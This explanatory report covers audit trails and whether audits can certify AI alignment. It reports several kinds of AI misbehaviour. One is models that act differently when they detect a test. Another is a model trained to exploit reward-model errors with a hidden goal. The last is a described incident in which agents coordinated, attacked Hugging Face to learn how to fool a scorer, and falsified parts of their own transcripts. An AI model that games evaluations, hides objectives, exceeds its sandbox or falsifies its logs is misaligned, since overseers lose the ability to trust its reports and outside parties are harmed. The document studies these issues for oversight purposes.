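People with physical injuries will also be able to use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The patient in the allergy case could use this against the company that built the clinical assistant, if the assistant was put on the market after that date. The directive does not cover purely financial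 losses, so the loan applicant could not use it.

A deployer can reduce the problem by contract before it starts using a system. A lender, for example, could require the vendor to rerun the original model on request, record the version, inputs, score and threshold for every decision, and keep those records for as long as an applicant can sue. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small lender may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The small lender may then be safer using a simpler model that it can run and explain on its own.

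## Whether an audit can certify that a system is aligned

The lender's duties to keep records and give reasons mostly concern decisions its system has already made. The engineer who maintains the system wants to know whether it will go wrong again. To answer her, an auditor would have to certify that the system is aligned. Certification here means a well-supported claim about how the system will behave, including in situations nobody has tested.

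Auditors also certify facts about the past, for example that a log is intact and shows no breach of a written rule. A good audit trail is often enough for that, but not to certify that a system is aligned.

### Three agents with the same test record

The basic argument against such certificates is that an audit trail contains only a finite number of past cases. For any finite set of cases, two systems could behave identically in all of them and differently in the next one. The trail therefore can't establish which system the lender has. Model A, which refuses people for their debts, and Model B, which refuses them for their postcodes, could be such a pair.

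Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this argument to alignment tests, with a toy example. A software agent has to cross a grid that contains fatal lava tiles. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge over the lava. In real use, the guardrails are there only half the time. The tester might have any of three agents:

- an agent that avoids lava with or without guardrails
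- an agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them
- an agent that takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps

All three cross safely in the tests, so a perfect log of the 1,000 runs would not reveal which agent the tester has.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises the example. It assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is being tested, and that at least two possible models behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can determine which of those models the evaluator has.

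The theorem assumes that two such models exist, which is already most of its conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility result. The theorem also doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce a model that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro showed that such a model can exist, by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to comply when the prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

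Certainty is the wrong standard for an audit. Engineers certify bridges even though nobody can deduce from past loads that a bridge will hold tomorrow. An auditor might reasonably settle for a low probability of harm, and whether a system meets that standard is a statistical question. But engineers have reliable theories of how steel behaves under loads they haven't tried, and a bridge doesn't react to an inspection. Nobody has a comparable theory that connects a language model's behaviour in tests to its behaviour elsewhere.

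### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that can approve loans, write to applicants and move money. An auditor runs it 10,000 times and finds no violation of the lender's rules. If p is the chance of a violation in each run, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, the auditor solves

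(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n. Any higher rate of violations would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. If the agent takes a million actions a day, the limits are:

| Clean runs | Upper limit for the violation rate | Violations per day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |
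| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The agent may never break a rule, but 10,000 clean runs can't rule out 300 violations a day. The lender might accept 300 badly worded letters a day, but it can't accept 300 applicants' files being sent to strangers.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that future cases resemble the tested ones. If the auditor wrote 100 scenarios and ran 100 slight variations of each, the agent might behave the same way in all variations of a scenario. The auditor would then have closer to 100 independent observations than 10,000, and the limit would be about 3 in 100. Even that limit may not apply to different kinds of cases, since an agent tested only on salaried applicants might treat self-employed applicants differently.

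The remaining assumption is that testing doesn't change the agent's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant difference as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In the paper's invented example, a model deceives its users in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is no more than 10%. If the model's rate of deception is 20 percentage points higher in real use than in tests, the true rate is 25% and the claim is false.

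More runs don't solve this problem if the auditor only averages the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two models. One always behaves well in test-like conditions and never does in conditions like real use. The other behaves well half the time in both. In an evaluation that mixes the two kinds of conditions equally, both models score 50%, however many runs the auditor adds. To tell them apart, she has to measure the two conditions separately and compare the results.

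Some findings remain valid even when behaviour differs between tests and real use. If a model did something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it. An upper limit on violations also holds in real use if the test conditions made violations more likely. An auditor could therefore test the lending agent under unusual pressure and with many temptations. But she would need a reason to believe that these conditions increased violations, since an implausible temptation might reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

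### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well with one model could produce near-random answers from another.

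They report the results as AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. All three companies have since released newer models, which will probably score higher if the trend has continued.

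These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks. A model at work on a loan application may never consider whether the application is real. Li and colleagues and Vishwarupe and colleagues also collect rates from earlier work, in which nobody had asked the models:

| Model and setting | Kind of evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tests for scheming | Statements in the reasoning text | Up to a third of runs |
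| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over the course of training | Statements by the model | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Statements by the model | About 9% of transcripts |
| Anthropic's study, coding problems from SWE-bench Verified | Internal states | About 26% of problems |
| Anthropic's study, a test of destructive coding | Internal states | 16% |
| Anthropic's study, real conversations whose users had opted in | Internal states | Under 1% |

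Other researchers found much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the share of reasoning texts that treated the task as a test stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such statements, but calls it a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The rates probably also depend on how artificial each test looks, so no single figure applies to models in general.

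A model might recognise a test without behaving differently, so the best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that changed how much models reasoned about being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they introduced it. OpenAI and Apollo also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

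*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action. I is how much information the model's observations contain about whether it is in a test. If I is zero, the behaviour can't differ. If the observations reveal the test completely, I is about 0.69 and the formula sets no useful limit. To guarantee that a violation rate changes by no more than 3 in 10,000, the auditor would need I to be at most 0.000000045. With AUROC scores of 0.76 and above, current tests are far from meeting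 that requirement.

An audit trail can help here because it contains real cases. Replaying the lender's actual applications gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than inventing applicants would. But the agent might detect that the payments it makes during a replay never arrive.

### Proofs that no general method exists

Some researchers argue from computer science that no method, even one that examines a system's code, could certify every safe system. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper can read the code, run it for as long as it likes, and accept any evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

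If a program breaks a rule against opening a certain safe, the gatekeeper can prove the violation by running the program until it opens the safe. But another program might search for the solution to a puzzle and open the safe only if it finds one. That program obeys the rule exactly when its search never succeeds. A method that could confirm compliance for every program that obeys the rule could therefore also confirm that every endless search never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no such method exists.

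One program of this kind checks even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the 18th century that no such number exists (Goldbach's conjecture), but nobody has proved it. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it did not open the safe. Certifying that it never will would require proving the conjecture.

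The results differ between rules:

| Rule | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these rules, judged only up to a time limit | Yes | Yes, but for some programs only by running them for nearly the whole time |

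No finite log can prove that a lender broke a rule to answer every customer eventually, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. This is a reason to write rules with deadlines. If the rule is to answer within 30 days, the log can show whether the lender did.

Pérez-Acle cautions that the theorems concern the worst case and do not show that deployed agents fail or how likely harm is. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical and came mainly from programs designed to cause it. An auditor can easily certify a program that contains no instruction for opening the safe. A gatekeeper can also use a checkable list that includes everything it has to allow and nothing it has to refuse, without reaching a verdict on every program. The lender could allow only programs assembled from a few approved commands, though it would then refuse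 some harmless ones.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) extends this kind of argument to neural networks. Deciding whether an alignment property holds for every possible input is NP-hard for networks that process an input in a single pass, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also argues that no verification method can be sound, practical and complete over all inputs at once. An auditor could keep soundness and practicality by certifying only a limited range of inputs. That range could include every realistic applicant for the old loan model with three inputs, but not for an agent that reads letters.

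In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove related limits on filters, the programs that block harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve. They prove that if a filter runs much faster than the model, then for any varied source of harmless requests, there is a model with harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from the harmless ones. A second theorem shows that when an answer's harm is hard to judge, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail.

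This theorem is relevant to audit trails because an auditor who has only a log of requests and answers works with the same material as a filter on answers. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditing bodies should have access to a model's internals, such as its weights. But they prove only that some models, which they construct for the purpose, defeat every such filter. They don't show that any model in use has this property, or that an auditor with the weights would find the harm.

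### Whether deeper access helps

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that being able to query a model (black-box access) is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also be able to examine the model's internals, training data and documentation.

Two research teams at Anthropic tested auditors with different levels of access in 2025. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how they built a model with a secret goal. They first taught it about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. In later tests, the model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently acquired the general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

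Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is usually all an outside auditor can do. It did not discover the goal, although in principle it could have.

This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but four teams are a small sample. The training data also contained documents about the errors that the model later exploited, so a team could make progress by searching the data. A flaw that emerges by accident may have no such documents in the training data. The three successful teams show only that auditors can find a planted goal. If they had found nothing, they could not have concluded that the model had no hidden goal.

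A larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced different results on which kinds of access matter. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Some of the behaviours appear in most conversations and others only in specific contexts, according to Anthropic's web page about the project. All the models were trained not to confess when asked directly.

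Sheshadri and colleagues then had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools. This result may be consistent with the earlier game, in which the successful teams also had the training data and human investigators chose how to use it. But it suggests that access to the weights is of limited use until auditors have better tools for interpreting them.

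Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier for the agent to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made the audits harder. A high success rate on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an audit would succeed on a model whose flaws have an unknown origin.

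Access to a model's internals can help auditors deal with evaluation awareness even if they can't read the model's goals. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which strengthening or removing the internal patterns associated with being in a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. An auditor with the weights could run the lending agent with and without these patterns and compare the rates of violations. If the rate rose without them, she would know that the ordinary test results were too favourable. If it did not, she would have some reassurance, though she might not have removed the patterns completely.

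Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and measure it. Researchers can try to infer a model's objective from its behaviour, but usually several objectives fit. The lending agent might refuse risky applicants to limit defaults, or to avoid the extra paperwork they cause. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that report a single best guess, and propose a Bayesian audit instead. The auditor assigns probabilities to the possible objectives and revises them as evidence comes in. She can then report how uncertain she still is, but her conclusions cover only the objectives she included at the start.

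Any certificate also becomes less reliable when the developer updates the model. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that certifying a model requires examining not only its answers but also its weights, the method of updating it, or its behaviour after an update. If the lender's vendor retrains the agent every month, a certificate for the January version is weak evidence that the February version is aligned.

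*Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can verify, argues that such tests can't establish the absence of hidden objectives, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to do so either. But it considers the tests often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences, such as demographic bias. An auditor could therefore support the claim that the lending agent approves equally qualified men and women at similar rates, but not the claim that it has no objective that might lead it to act against the lender.

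### Detection and blame without a certificate

Even if no audit trail can certify alignment, a trail can limit the damage when a system is not aligned. Suppose the lending agent passes 10,000 tests but violates a rule in 3 of every 10,000 actions. If it takes a million actions on its first day, it commits about 300 violations. If the log is complete and software can check the rule, the lender can find the violations that evening and stop the agent. If the software checks each action before it happens, the lender can prevent most of the violations.

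The log also adds to the statistical evidence. After ten days without a violation, the agent has taken 10 million actions, and the upper limit falls to 3 in 10 million, or about one violation every three days. These actions come from real use, so evaluation awareness is less of a worry, although the agent might behave differently if it could tell which actions the software checks. The count must restart whenever the vendor updates the model. This approach also suits only harms that the lender can detect and tolerate, not failures so serious that they must not happen even once.

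Trails can also deter people. An employee who knows that a protected log will show who switched off a control has a reason to leave it on. A log may not deter an AI system in the same way. If a model does behave better because it expects someone to read the log, that behavior is weaker evidence of alignment.

Nian and colleagues consider the objection that better alignment will make records less important. They reply that many failures come from the system around the model, such as when an outside service changes, a tool behaves unexpectedly, or someone approves an action by mistake. Suppose the agent sends a file to the wrong address because a supplier changed the format of its address database. A perfectly aligned model could make this error, and without a record of what the database returned, the lender might wrongly blame the model. The lender would therefore need auditability to assign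 blame even if it had good evidence of alignment.

### Provenance as a precondition

Any claim about a system's alignment also depends on knowing that the evidence came from that system. The lender could submit a well-behaved model for the audit and use a cheaper one for its customers. It could also answer the auditor's questions with replies its staff prepared.

*Anchored Causal Verification*, a post on AI alignment, proposes a check against prepared or replayed answers. The auditor reveals new information, such as a random value, only after the test has begun. The system must then produce an output that depends on that information, and cryptographic commitments fix the order of events. If the system passes, it can't have computed the complete answer in advance. The method is narrow by design and doesn't verify whether the answer is true, the reasoning is good, or the system is aligned.

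If the lender's agent sends an applicant's file to a stranger, the incident counts against a claim that the agent is aligned, even if nobody used cryptography. The post therefore goes too far in arguing that claims of alignment are impossible to refute without this kind of provenance. Provenance matters more for favourable evidence, because a clean test result is worthless if it came from another model or from a script. A different model could also react to a random value, so the auditor would need to combine the proposed check with attested hardware or a proof of inference, which can tie an output to a particular model. The post leaves open whether a system could pass the check while relying on a prepared strategy.

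### Proof of the rules in force

Some proposals promise to make alignment itself verifiable. Reilly (2026), in *Cognitive Trust Stack (CTS)*, describes a framework meant to turn alignment into "a cryptographically provable fact". The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and Reilly is its only author. The framework has five layers:

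1. The organisation writes its rules for the AI system in a file.
2. It deposits the file in a public archive, which gives it a permanent identifier.
3. It records the file's hash in the Bitcoin blockchain as a timestamp.
4. Its software puts the rules in front of every request to the model.
5. Outsiders check the hash, the proof of the timestamp and the date.

If the lender used this framework and someone later claimed that its agent had no rule against sharing applicants' files, the lender could prove that it had published such a rule before deployment. It also couldn't quietly rewrite the rule after an incident. This would settle some disputes about what the lender had promised.

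However, the required checks in the fifth layer all concern files and dates, not what the model did. The draft's example of a rule is "No generation of harmful or deceptive content". Its demonstration program places that rule and five others above a user's request and displays the combined text. This shows that the program can add the rules to a prompt, but not that a model follows them. A model can ignore an instruction, misinterpret it, or follow it only in tests.

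Reilly concedes much of this. The draft says, in substance, that the framework does not guarantee AI safety, since it verifies declared rules but not whether they are sufficient. It also acknowledges that, without a separate layer of auditing, the framework can't ensure that the software adds the rules to each request. The draft recommends, but does not require, that organisations log a hash of the rules with every request.

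An auditor needs that log even to establish which rules were in force. The blockchain entry proves that the lender's file existed in March, but not that the agent received it with a particular request in June. If the lender had logged the file's hash with each request, protected the log, and could prove that the logged text was what the model received, an auditor could establish that the agent shared a file despite being instructed not to. The lender could then no longer blame a missing instruction.

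## Three investigations that depended on records

The loan and allergy examples assume that the logs contain everything needed, but investigators of real failures have to work with the records that organisations happened to keep. They had detailed computer records in three cases: the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the dispute over the UK Post Office's Horizon system, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but the dispute shows what can happen when courts treat a computer's records as proof.

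### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

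Uber held most of the evidence. It gave the investigators the system's data for the whole trip, video from inside and outside the car, and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Volvo, which built the car, had installed its own recording modules, and their data on the car's motion agreed with Uber's. Volvo's modules did not record what Uber's software detected, so for that the investigators relied on Uber. From its data they produced this timeline:

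| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The system classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
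| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this was no longer possible and that a collision was imminent. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel at 0.02 seconds.

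This log establishes what the system detected and when, which is part of what the system represented, one of the five senses of "knew". Even an accurate log is easy to misread. In the last two seconds, the car had begun to slow down for a right turn it had already planned, but the falling speeds in the log look like a reaction to the pedestrian.

The log does not explain why the system failed to recognise the danger for more than four seconds. It reported no sensor faults, and it had detected her in good time. The NTSB found the reasons in the design of the software:

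- The system did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- Each time it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new object and could not work out that she was crossing the road.
- After detecting an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms.
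- After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It would not do so merely to make the impact less severe.

Investigators used simulations to find out whether a different design would have helped. Uber simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. However, Uber ran the simulation itself, and because it had changed several features at once, the result does not show which change mattered most.

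Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated how its braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre also tested a real Volvo of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

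The records were more decisive about the operator. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Police obtained a streaming company's records, which showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. In the video, she looks down at the centre of the car from six seconds to about one second before the impact.

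The video from the front camera was genuine but misleading. In it, the road looks very dark and the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the video suggested. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

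The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It learned about Uber's practices mainly from interviews and company documents. Uber had no formal safety plan, and a few months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber recorded its operators on video, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

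### The Post Office's Horizon records

Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of Post Office branches across the UK. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches as independent contractors, generally had to make up any shortfall Horizon reported. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In a judgment on the reliability of Horizon, the High Court (2019) considered expert evidence and the system's audit data. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) explains that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for the subpostmasters. Green was their leading barrister, but the court's documents support the account. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*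 (2019) lists the faults and the years they occurred, starting with one that caused receipts and payments not to match. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

A tamper-evident log would have helped with some of these failures and made others worse. The following examples use invented figures:

| What happens | What a tamper-evident log would do |
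|---|---|
| An engineer changes a stored payment from £500 to £5,000 | Expose the change, if someone outside the company holds an earlier hash |
| An engineer remotely adds a transaction under his own name | Preserve the entry and show that the subpostmaster did not make it |
| An engineer remotely adds a transaction under the subpostmaster's name | Preserve a false entry |
| A software fault records one cash delivery of £8,000 twice | Preserve a false entry |
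| A payment never reaches the log because the connection fails | Show nothing |

In the cash delivery example, Horizon would expect £16,000 in the branch, but the subpostmaster would have only £8,000, so she would appear to have lost £8,000. Every hash would match and every signature would be valid, so the prosecution could truthfully tell the court that nobody had altered the record. To defend herself, she would need evidence from outside the log, such as the delivery receipt or reports of the same fault at other branches. The last example in the table illustrates the completeness problem.

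In the 2019 trial, the experts relied heavily on Fujitsu's records of known errors and its engineers' notes on particular incidents. These records helped show that the accounts could be wrong. A subpostmaster facing prosecution usually did not have this evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled it.

Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault in a system she could not inspect.

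Reform has been slow. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by a special law in 2024 but did not change the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it, which left the rule in force. Lawmakers would repeat the mistake if they simply accepted a valid hash chain as evidence that a computer had worked correctly, as the cash delivery example shows.

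The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams has also investigated what people at the Post Office knew. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that some employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The branch accounts could not have shown what employees knew, so the inquiry relied on witnesses and internal documents.

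### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. Agents that should have been working in isolation began to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

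OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they had to work with:

- more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought
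- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

OpenAI held all the data. The investigators spent six days at its offices and could request more data, but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

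The records established the broad course of events. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The timing was less precise than in Tempe because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times were known.

The reason for the agents' attack was harder to determine. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues revised this account, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

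They based this on several kinds of evidence. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. The agents had also found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they wrote in their chains of thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. Their messages show that they had been working on ways to fool the scorer before the attack, and that the attack grew out of this work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others.

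The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. A log of actions alone would have shown the agents attacking another company for information they didn't need, but not why. The reasoning text showed the false belief behind the attack.

This is good evidence of motive but not conclusive, because a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The messages and the risks the agents took support the investigators' account, but a direct test would provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers could tell new agents that the scorer checks only the final answer and see whether they still attack. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

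The investigators were unusually open about the weaknesses of their records. To check how complete the transcripts were, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They estimate that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a rare practical way to test whether records are complete, and they could try it because they had two records of the same activity. But both records came from OpenAI, and some agents had also communicated outside the message board.

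The agents had falsified some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one entry showed a different action from the one the agent had carried out. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but could not rule out more skilful ones. A hash chain would only have preserved the false entries. To prevent them, a developer would have to record actions at a point the agents cannot access.

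Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analyst did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

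Wijk and colleagues therefore call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. They could not rule out that the AI analysts had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no cases of this. Their main findings are still fairly credible because the messages, the actions and the reasoning text support the same conclusions. Their account of a single agent's intentions deserves more caution, especially where no person read the full transcript.

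Their investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way or whether OpenAI responded properly. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own technical report for answers to those questions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted that it had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI (2026) also claims in the report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check the report's claims.

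METR has called for wider investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Transcripts of the attack would not be enough to settle these questions, because they begin after the training that shaped the model.

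### What the records answered in each case

In all three cases, the records could answer what the computer system had stored, though not whether it was true or why it had happened:

| Question | Tempe | Horizon | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system record? | The log answered this | The accounts answered this | The messages and transcripts largely answered this |
| Were the entries true? | Volvo's data confirmed the car's motion | Investigators needed error reports and expert evidence | Comparisons helped, but some false entries may remain |
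| Why did the system behave as it did? | Investigators needed the software's design and simulations | Investigators needed expert analysis of the software | Reasoning text suggested a motive, but nobody tested it on the main model |
| Did the organisation act properly? | Investigators needed interviews and company documents | Judges and the inquiry needed witnesses and internal documents | The independent investigation did not cover this |

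The Hugging Face case comes closest to an exception, because the record included an explanation in the agents' reasoning text. But the agents had written that explanation themselves, so the investigators had to compare it with what the agents did.

In each case, the organisation under scrutiny held most of the evidence. The NTSB has a legal mandate to investigate accidents, and it could compare Uber's data with records from Volvo and a streaming company. Wijk and colleagues worked by agreement with OpenAI. They acknowledge that their report's possible effect on developers' willingness to invite outside investigators influenced some decisions during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. The subpostmasters had to sue to get much of the evidence they needed.

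Tempe and Horizon also show why investigators cannot always believe the computer over the person. In Tempe, the operator's account was wrong. It conflicted with the tablet's log, the video and the streaming company's data, which came from separate systems and agreed with one another. In the Horizon cases, the records were wrong, and many subpostmasters correctly insisted that they had taken nothing. The case against a subpostmaster often depended on figures from Horizon alone.
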